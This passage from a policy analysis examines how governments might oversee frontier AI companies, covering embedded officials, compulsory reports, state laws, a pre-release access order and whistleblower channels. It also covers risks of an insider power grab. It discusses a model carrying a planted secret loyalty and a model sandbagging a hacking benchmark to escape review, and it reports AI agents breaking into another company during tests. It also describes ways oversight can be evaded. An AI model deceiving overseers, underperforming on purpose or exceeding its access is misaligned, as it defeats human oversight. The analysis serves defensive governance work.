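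Huawei paid all the centre's costs and employed its staff, but GCHQ could block any appointment through security vetting. All staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. Getting it typically took six months, and newcomers worked under escort until they had it. By 2013 the director was a former deputy director at GCHQ, who alone controlled the centre's budget. No technical employee depended on anyone in China for pay or promotion.

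Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, objected in its June 2013 report *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure* that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff. The committee also found that Huawei did not begin to release all the necessary code until March 2012, more than a year after the centre opened. Only three of the five British telecoms companies that used Huawei equipment were using the centre.

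The national security adviser, Kim Darroch, reviewed the arrangement and kept the staff on Huawei's payroll. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he argued that employees could see the company's code and talk to its engineers in ways outsiders could not, partly because Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers. But he gave GCHQ the lead in choosing senior staff, and recommended an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

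The board started work in 2014 and met every quarter. Its members also included officials from several departments and people from the telecoms companies. It reported each year to the national security adviser, who passed the report to ministers and the parliamentary committee. It also hired the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check every year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

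The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that the centre's work had sufficiently reduced any risk to national security. Two years later the board lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance", which it repeated in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019).

The 2019 report explains why. During 2018 the centre's 38 staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic, such as default passwords, and some serious flaws from earlier evaluations were still present in newer versions. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre blamed these problems on poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state was responsible.

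A more fundamental problem was that the staff could not be sure the code they inspected was the code running in British networks. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into a form that machines can run. Huawei's conversion process was so disorderly that after eight years, inspectors with full access and first-rate skills still could not show that the inspected code matched the running code. By the end of 2020, Huawei had provided eight versions of its products that passed this check.

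An official at an AI company would face a similar difficulty, since the model the official sees might differ from the one that the twelve people with unguarded access are using. Comparing fingerprints of the two models' weights would make this easier to check than it was at Huawei, if the official could take the fingerprints independently on the machines where each copy runs.

The centre could not settle whether anyone had planted a weakness on purpose. Darroch noted in 2013 that every flaw found could be explained as an honest mistake, but a competent saboteur would choose a flaw that looks accidental. The staff also studied the equipment Huawei sold in Britain, not the decisions of its leaders in China. That suited a country worried about its phone network, but a similar centre at an AI company would examine the finished model and miss a confidential project.

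The centre was credible mainly because its reports embarrassed the company that paid for it. The board published detailed technical findings, and its members, including the Huawei executive, unanimously agreed on the 2019 report. Huawei also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate, because it hoped to show other governments that they could trust its equipment. A chief executive planning to seize power would care less about future sales, but would still need to look cooperative until the plan was ready.

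Even so, the centre's independence needed constant defense. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records that a contractual matter had limited officials' freedom to choose which products the centre examined. In December 2020, Huawei let lapse the letter that gave the centre's director authority over money and hiring. It also delivered six of nine pieces of hardware late. The board was satisfied that the late deliveries had not harmed the centre's work, but it insisted that no contract should restrict officials' choice of products. A company that wanted to obstruct inspectors could use similar delays and contract terms.

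In July 2020 the government ordered Huawei's removal from Britain's 5G mobile networks by 2027, without waiting for the centre to find a decisive flaw. New American sanctions on the company had made officials doubt that they could still vouch for some of its products. The government has also published no reports on the centre since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, so outsiders no longer get the evidence that made the centre persuasive.

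### Lessons from other security rules

The Huawei centre is a single case. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for the research organization RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven American regimes that make private organizations protect dangerous or sensitive things, including nuclear plants, chemical stores, medical records and military secrets. They wanted to know what would make AI companies improve their security.

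Organizations often fail to follow the rules when nobody independent checks. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and the Pentagon has since required outside assessments for many contracts. Health regulators found similar failures when they began to audit hospitals and insurers that had previously assessed themselves. An AI company's annual assurance that nobody has tampered with its models would probably be no more reliable.

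Inspectors are also scarce. The office that enforces medical privacy covers more than a million organizations and at one point had 60 investigators. Staffing AI oversight would be easier because there are only a few frontier companies, so an agency could keep several people at each.

Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. They usually give an organization time to correct a fault, and inspectors often act as advisers who help it comply. This works well when the organization has been careless, but a chief executive who had planted a secret loyalty in an AI model would use the extra time to hide it. An embedded official would therefore need to know in advance which findings to report straight to the FBI without warning management.

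Mitch and colleagues could not tell which regime produced the best security, because too little data is public. The regimes were also designed on the assumption that an organization's leaders want to protect what they hold, or will do so under pressure, so they provide no test of what happens when the person at the top is the threat.

### How a posting can fail

An honest embedded official can still fail by relying on the company to explain what its records mean. Resident inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while leaking acid ate a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Workers discovered the damage in March 2002. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, later paid $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the regulator about earlier inspections. The inspectors had the right to look, but they and their superiors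 trusted what the company told them. In an AI company, signs of this problem would include reports that repeat the company's own summaries and an official who always speaks to researchers with a manager in the room.

An official placed inside an AI company may also hope to work there later. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. The Government Accountability Office found that in 2019, 14 large defense contractors employed more than 1,700 former senior and procurement officials from the Defense Department. AI companies recruit from the agencies too. Paul Nakasone stepped down as director of the NSA in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. He brought knowledge of security to the board, but an NSA officer posted to OpenAI today would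 know that the agency's former director helps govern the company, and that a good relationship with it might lead to a much better-paid job.

Banning officials from working for the company for several years after their posting would reduce the temptation. It would also make the post harder to fill, and LawAI already considers hiring very difficult. The government's faster hiring routes routinely take three to six months, so an agency that began recruiting on the day the hypothetical project started would probably still be interviewing when it ended, and the person it chose would then have to wait for a clearance.

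Pay also makes it harder for agencies to recruit experts. Most federal salaries are capped at just under $200,000 a year, while Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000 before stock. Industry experts often hold shares or options in AI companies, and conflict-of-interest rules may require them to sell. One program lets agencies borrow outside experts and share the cost of their salaries, but it excludes for-profit companies. Most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

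CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had slightly more than 20 staff in late 2025. Placing three officials at each of five companies would take 15 people, most of a team that size. If each company needed 38 experts, as many as the Huawei centre had in 2018, five companies would need 190. LawAI proposes a reserve corps of experts whom the government clears and trains in advance, but it designed the corps for emergencies lasting weeks or months, not for permanent posts.

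An official's own agency may undermine their oversight of an AI company. Carmen Segarra joined the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in 2011 as an examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and fired her in 2012 when she refused. The New York Fed denied that this was the reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without ruling on who was right. She had secretly recorded meetings in which her colleagues discussed Goldman's conduct with great caution, and the recordings prompted a Senate hearing. Superiors at a national security agency might be just as reluctant to upset an AI company whose models the armed forces depend on.

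Loyalties can also become mixed when company leaders enter government service. In June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the startup Thinking Machines Lab. They were to serve about 120 hours a year and keep their company jobs. The Army said they would not work on projects that involved their employers.

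Commissioning AI company executives as officers gives the Army advice it could hardly afford to buy, and officers who serve 120 hours a year don't command anything important. But the commissions make it less clear who is overseeing whom. An executive could outrank an Army captain posted to their company. The executives would also get to know the generals who decide whether to renew their companies' contracts, and a chief executive with friends at that level could get a difficult official transferred.

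### How embedded officials score

An official with a legal right to be in the building would have a very different chance of catching the hypothetical chief executive than one who is there at the company's invitation. The scores for officials with a legal right assume that they have the access to records, staff and meetings described above, and that they do not report through any agency that buys the company's models.

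| Test | By invitation | With legal rights | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the top leaders | No | Partly | A chief executive can end an invited posting. A legal right covers the chief executive's own account, but superiors may still be unwilling to act on what it shows. |
| Has sources the company does not control | No | Partly | The company keeps the logs, though private talks with staff and a cloud provider's records would help to check them. |
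| Can detect a hidden loyalty | Rarely | Partly | The official needs the training data, enough time to read it and rare technical skills. |
| Sees internal use | Partly | Yes | This is the strongest reason for a posting, because the official is there months before any release. |
| Can act in time | Rarely | Partly | The official could notice a strange project within days, but a court or another agency would have to stop it. |
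| Cannot use the capability itself | Mostly | Partly | Reading records gives no power over a model, but a thorough search may require the version without safeguards. |

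## Classified reports and early government access to models

An embedded official reads a company's records on site. Two less demanding arrangements are for the company to send the government reports or to let officials test a model before release. Frontier companies already do some of both, and the newest federal rules depend on these arrangements. In both cases, the company decides much of what the government sees.

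### What a report could contain

A useful report could list large computing projects with their owners and purposes. For each unreleased model, it could state what the model can do, when staff began using it and who may use it without safeguards. It could also describe incidents, such as a theft of model weights or an executive switching off monitoring, and changes in who controls the company, such as a new owner, a new trustee or new voting rules.

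In the hypothetical company, a complete register would list the twelve people with unguarded access, and a complete report of computing use would include the confidential project. Neither would reveal the model's loyalty, because the chief executive would describe the project as safety research.

A compulsory report could still help, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, even if the statement is not under oath. Suppose companies had to report whether anyone had trained a model to favor a particular person or group. A chief executive who knew of such training would have to admit it, refuse to answer, or lie and commit a crime. That choice would come months before the sale to the defense agency, when the FBI might otherwise have no crime to investigate. If the executive chose to lie, the employees preparing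 the answer would have to decide whether to take part. No federal or state rule appears to require companies to report this.

Classified reports also need competent readers. They would go to cleared staff at the receiving agency and perhaps to the intelligence committees of Congress, whose members rarely have the training to spot a suspicious computing schedule. The NSA has technical staff, but their instructions are to focus on hacking and foreign spies. CAISI has only a small staff.

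### The compulsory federal reports of 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a compulsory reporting system. Biden's Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, required companies to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Probably no model then in use had been trained with that much computation. Companies had to describe the training they were doing or planning, how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, and who owned and possessed the model's weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

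The Commerce Department began collecting information from AI companies in January 2024 and proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September. It had not finished the rule when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. The government never published what companies had reported, so outsiders cannot tell how useful the reports were.

The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could evade human control through deception. This comes close to describing a secretly loyal model, except that such a model does not evade the control of the person it serves. The order's questions about weights concerned theft, and a list of who possesses the weights doesn't show who may use the model without safeguards. The order's strength was that companies had to report while they were training a model, whether or not they planned to release it, and could not lawfully decline.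 The federal scheme that followed in 2026 is voluntary and does not require reports during training.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have since written mandatory rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most of its duties to developers that have trained a model above the same 10²⁶ threshold and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

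Unlike most rules, SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from that use. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so California has a confidential reporting system even though it has no intelligence agency. The office coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, and it would need outside help to judge a claim about a model's hidden goals.

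The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines whether the summaries would mention the hypothetical plot. The harm must meet the scale set in Anthropic's draft bill, and it must come from a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A government takeover by a chief executive using an obedient model fits none of these categories well.

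The most promising clause in SB 53 counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. A secretly loyal model would deceive almost everyone at the company. But the company decides whether an incident has occurred, and its lawyers could argue that the chief executive's instructions are the developer's instructions. The published framework must also cover how the company prevents unauthorized changes to unreleased weights, including changes by insiders, but the chief executive in the example authorized the change, so it may not count as unauthorized.

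New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely copies California's definitions but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026 and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, adds annual independent audits from 2028. These audits could be an improvement if auditors may examine training records and the chief executive's account, but an auditor who only checks whether the company follows its published framework will miss a plot that the framework doesn't mention.

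California and New York can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation. That is about a millionth of Anthropic's value, which Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) put at more than $900 billion. The laws may work better by making staff write things down and sign them.

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents, which had been working on tests of an unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that the state laws did not cover the incident. No federal law required a report either, although the EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. If state laws miss a break-in that another company noticed, they will almost certainly miss a plot known only to insiders.

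### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The federal government now relies on early access to AI models. Trump nearly signed an earlier version of Executive Order 14409 in May 2026 but called it off, telling reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. That draft, which Gizmodo reproduced in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let companies give the government access to a model up to 90 days before wider release. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, had warned Trump that a voluntary review might eventually become mandatory. More than 60 conservative leaders, including Steve Bannon, had urged Trump to sign.

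Trump signed the order on June 2, with the draft's 90 days cut to 30. Companies had asked for 14, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. The rest of the section on frontier models matches the draft almost word for word. The signed order sets out the following process.

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of how well a model can hack. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model.
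2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and defense officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and permitted uses apply to that access.
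5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defenses.

The choice of partners affects the risk of an insider power grab. Each hospital network or power company that receives the model makes access less exclusive, but a chief executive and an official could also agree on partners who are friends of both. The order sets no public criteria for choosing partners.

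The order also rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. But that limit applies only to the section on frontier models and leaves the government's other powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to shut down Anthropic's models. Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with the government approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). A company that declines to volunteer therefore can't be sure what the government will do.

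### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the detailed framework for this process by their August deadline and went over it with companies at the White House on August 4, but then declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government did not have to broadcast the framework just because it was unclassified. Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so they have had to work partly from memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished on September 10.

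Public information about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the company keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Companies should submit models that are close to release, and officials from several agencies will review them. During the review, the models are to stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

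Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets that last provision as a limit on the company's own staff. If that is correct and the limit also binds the chief executive, it would be the first federal restriction on internal use by a company's leaders, though only for 30 days. If the provision covers only the copy under review, it protects against theft but would not stop the twelve people in the example. Nobody outside the process can tell which interpretation is right.

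The number of companies taking part is also secret. In early August a White House official mentioned "many more" industry partners than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Participants may only have attended a meeting, and no official has published how many companies have handed over a model.

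Two other voluntary schemes make the count harder. CAISI has its own testing agreements, and it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" about internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories later agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, but there is no deadline for the auditor to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

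The NSA wants more than the framework offers. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, asked in August for access to all the models, but he did not name any companies or reveal whether any had shared an unreleased one. Defense One notes that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government network, or testing one for security. These kinds of access are very different for an overseer. Through the company's service, the NSA would see roughly what a paying customer sees. With a copy on its own network, it could run long tests that the company could not watch, but it would also gain the model's capabilities, for which it has its own uses.

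### What early access would miss

The benchmark measures hacking, so a hidden loyalty has no effect on the score. The chief executive's model would pass through the process like any other, and the company could advertise that the government had reviewed it. A cleverer loyal model might deliberately do badly on the hacking test to stay below the threshold, and the government would have no reason to review it.

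The company in the example uses the model internally for four months before the sale. If the model did qualify, a 30-day review would begin about three months into that period, and the draft's 90-day review would have begun after about one. Both would come too late to stop the loyalty from being planted, but the longer review would have left the model much less time to work on its successor.

Long pre-release reviews are becoming harder to fit between model releases. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that found a median of 49 days between a leading lab's releases in 2026. At that pace, a 30-day review takes up about three fifths of the time between releases, and a 90-day review would still be running when the next model arrived. An overseer who wants to see models earlier would probably do better to follow their training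 continuously than to lengthen the review at the end.

Early access could catch more if officials also asked for a sample of the training data, which the secret-loyalty experiments suggested may reveal more than questioning the model. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about training data and red-team results. Those questions could be the most valuable part of the process, but companies may refuse to answer them because the arrangement is voluntary.

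### What secrecy protects and what it hides

The case for secrecy became stronger in December 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, partly because it feared China would steal it. Officials then issued a public warning and instructions for moving to safer encryption.

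The discovery stayed secret for months. Announcing it in the summer would have shown hostile governments where to look before anyone had instructions for protecting themselves. Companies also report more freely when rivals cannot read what they say. This case is the best available evidence that companies can use private reports to give the government a serious warning. But these companies wanted the government to know, and the chief executive in the example would not. It is also unclear whether all the companies paused.

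VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The article cites unnamed sources and gives no reasons for the rejections. The reasons may have been good, but a company refused unfairly would have no published standard to appeal to, and might keep quiet to avoid worse treatment. Officials could also approve a friendly company's model without anyone noticing.

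*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that critics on both left and right have asked for the framework's release. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that outsiders cannot judge whether the tests are any good. Lori Trahan, the House Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". The objection about test quality is the hardest to answer, because a flawed test would reassure officials while the people most likely to spot the flaw would never see it.

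Unpredictable decisions also have a commercial cost. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) warns that customers may turn to Chinese models if they think a "black-box" government process can cut off American ones. It also reports that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, though other news may have contributed.

Classified reports could also be stolen. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. In 2015 the government discovered that hackers had taken the background-check records of more than 20 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. A collection of reports on how each frontier company trains and protects its models would be at least as attractive to hackers.

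The number of models reviewed, the number delayed, the agency that made each decision and the rules for choosing trusted partners could be public without harm. There are good reasons to keep the test questions, the threshold and each company's technical details secret. A fellowship project described in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* would publish the criteria for partners and add independent assessment.

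### What an employee may lawfully report

A chief executive plotting a power grab most needs to fear a report from an employee. Suppose an engineer at the hypothetical company finds the poisoned conversations. The company's technical details are probably trade secrets, and the engineer has probably signed an agreement not to share them.

The engineer may lawfully call the FBI anyway. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects anyone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer needs neither a clearance nor the company's permission. But the engineer must suspect a violation, and planting a loyalty may break no law by itself, so the engineer would do best to report the planned sale to the defense agency as a possible fraud. The Act protects against trade secret lawsuits but does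 not stop the company from firing the engineer.

Classified channels exist mainly for people who do classified work. An employee on a defense contract can use the Defense Department inspector general's hotline, which accepts classified complaints over secure networks. Federal law bars defense contractors from punishing staff who report contract-related crimes, or dangers to public safety, to an inspector general or a member of Congress. An employee who took classified details to a journalist, or to a lawyer without a clearance, could go to prison.

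Staff on intelligence contracts can also report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the concern is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress. An urgent concern has to involve an intelligence activity, such as an agency misusing a company's model, so a concern about the company's own commercial project would not normally qualify.

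The engineer, who works on commercial training, would therefore have no classified channel designed for the purpose. If the government had classified the confidential project, the engineer would be worse off, because they could then discuss it only with cleared officials who needed to know. A chief executive with friends in an agency might use classification to keep employees quiet.

California's SB 53 gives some extra protection to employees whose job is to deal with critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The engineer might not count as safety staff, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected breaches of law. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out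 any officer or director a report accuses. It is one of the few rules anywhere that cover cases where the wrongdoer runs the company.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with members of both parties. It would protect current and former staff and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would also stop companies from using employment agreements to waive those rights. Congress does not appear to have passed it. In remarks reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Trahan also argued that the most powerful labs should not be allowed to silence whistleblowers.

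### When the recipient is part of the problem

Legal protection helps little if the report reaches someone who is in the plot or protects the people in it. The 1998 Act has already failed this way once. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire, consulted the White House and the Justice Department, both of which answered to Trump, and did not send the complaint to Congress within the required seven days.

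Congress learned of the complaint because Atkinson told the committees that it existed. They received it on September 25, about six weeks after the officer filed it. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April. In January 2025 he dismissed about 17 more inspectors general. A judge later found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

An AI company's employee could face the same problem. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, now also chairs the task force that negotiates with the companies. He may handle a complaint about one of them well, but an employee who suspected that a chief executive and senior officials were working together could not be sure of that. Reporting channels are most vulnerable when they depend on one official. Sending a complaint simultaneously to an inspector general and to the leaders of both parties on the intelligence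 committees would make it much harder to bury. It would also increase the risk of a leak, but that risk seems worth taking when the accusation concerns a seizure of power.

### How reports and early access score

The scores cover the arrangements in place in December 2026. "Reports" means what companies send to the state or federal government, and "early access" means the process under Executive Order 14409.

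| Test | Reports | Early access | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the top leaders | Rarely | No | Leaders who sign a false report may commit a crime, but no form asks about their own use of models. The order tests the model alone. |
| Has sources the company does not control | No | Partly | The company writes its own reports. Officials can run their own tests, though the company chooses which version to hand over. Employees who speak up are the main independent source. |
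| Can detect a hidden loyalty | No | Rarely | The benchmark measures hacking, and reviewers may not receive the training data. |
| Sees internal use | Partly | No | California collects summaries of risks from internal use. Federal access starts at most 30 days before release to partners. |
| Can act in time | Rarely | Partly | Incident reports arrive after the event. Officials have reportedly held back some models, but a delayed release does not stop use inside the company. |
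| Cannot use the capability itself | Yes | No | A written report gives the reader no model to run, but access gives an agency some use of it. |

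## The risk that state insiders gain the capability instead

An agency that tests a company's models usually gets some use of them. If the agency's leaders, or the president they serve, wanted to seize power, its oversight of the company would have helped them.

1. An overseer needs access. A thorough search for a hidden loyalty takes the training data, the model's weights and perhaps a version without safeguards.
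2. Access gives the overseer the capability itself or leverage over the people who have it. An agency with a copy of a model can run it, and an agency that can delay a release can ask for favors.
3. Officials already command force. A chief executive would have to build an army of drones or subvert somebody else's, but a head of state starts with soldiers, police and prisons.
4. Oversight may therefore increase the number of people who could seize power, even if it makes every company insider less likely to succeed.

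Agencies do not always need access to a company's models to guard against a power grab, since officials can vet executives and read written reports without it. Giving an agency a model also does not always increase the danger. Forethought considers a single holder the most dangerous case and recommends sharing risky capabilities among several independent bodies. An agency that gets a model can therefore reduce the danger by ending the company's monopoly, as long as it stays independent of both the company and anyone in government who wants to misuse the model.

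### How a head of state or a general could do it

Forethought describes a military that buys robots to replace its soldiers as tension with a rival power rises. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. The robots will therefore carry out illegal orders in some situations, including orders that help a coup.

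In another scenario, a popular president puts AI systems throughout the executive branch and requires them to prioritize presidential directives. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead. Neither scenario involves a secret loyalty. An auditor would find the systems working exactly as their owners had specified, so tools for finding secret loyalties would be useless.

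A president could also misuse exclusive access. For example, a government might take control of AI development and reserve the best hacking tools for the president and a few senior officials. If the legislature opposed the president, he could hack into the military's AI systems, disable some and use the rest to impose martial law. In a slower version, a head of state could use a vast AI workforce to win landslide elections and take opponents to court, then stage a cyberattack, blame a foreign power and claim emergency powers.

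Military officers could seize power without the president. In Forethought's example, most of the armed forces rely on the same AI adviser. A few officers with clearance for advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell its users that a coup already has broad support. Plotters once captured radio stations to make their victory seem certain, and this would achieve the same effect more quickly.

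These scenarios depend on future AI, but armies already need fewer people for some tasks. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, cited Project Maven in a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to find targets, has reportedly cut the number of people needed for missile targeting from 2,000 to 20. If that figure is right, far fewer people are in a position to question an order.

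### The case against a single government project

The extreme form of state involvement is a single national project, like the one Aschenbrenner predicted. Forethought argues that it would make a coup more likely. Nobody outside the project would know enough about hidden loyalties to check its models for them, and the project's own AI systems might corrupt any check it ran on itself. When several developers are about equally advanced, each can use its models to monitor the others', but a single project would have no equal to monitor it. It would also have no competitors for customers, so it would have less reason to share its best capabilities. The government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single planted loyalty could reach every system they used.

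Forethought concedes that centralizing could reduce other risks by ending the race between companies, leaving more money for safety research and making it harder for foreign states to steal models. It calls the balance complex and opposes centralizing unless it is necessary to reduce those risks. Someone who fears a reckless race more than a coup could accept the whole analysis and still want a single project.

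If a government did centralize AI development in a single project, Forethought would want private companies to stay involved and several organizations to sell access to the project's models. It would also want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project, and no single official to control it. Ordinary oversight is far from a single project, but it moves closer each time the government gains a say over who may use a model.

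### Guarding the guardians

Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in armies. In *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996), Peter Feaver argued that a society creates armed forces because it fears its enemies, but then has to fear the armed forces too, because a military strong enough to protect a country is strong enough to take it over.

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver compared civilian leaders to employers who cannot see everything their staff do. Soldiers are more likely to do as civilians want when civilians watch them closely and punish disobedience. By the same reasoning, an agency that oversees an AI company is more likely to behave well if someone outside the agency can see how it uses its access and can punish misuse.

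Feaver's model assumes that the civilian at the top has a legitimate claim to obedience. If the president is plotting a power grab, close presidential control makes the agency a better tool for it. An agency that oversees AI companies therefore has to answer to Congress and the courts as well.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic remove its limits on how the military could use Claude. The dispute is the best evidence so far of how much pressure a national security agency can put on an AI company. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026).

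American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's contract terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but they ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system can choose a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

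In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into all its contracts for AI services.

Both sides had serious reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers wrote the surveillance laws before AI made it possible to learn so much about so many Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, the Pentagon thought the restrictions unnecessary because laws and military policies already covered those uses.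 It also objected to a private company having a veto over military decisions. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them.

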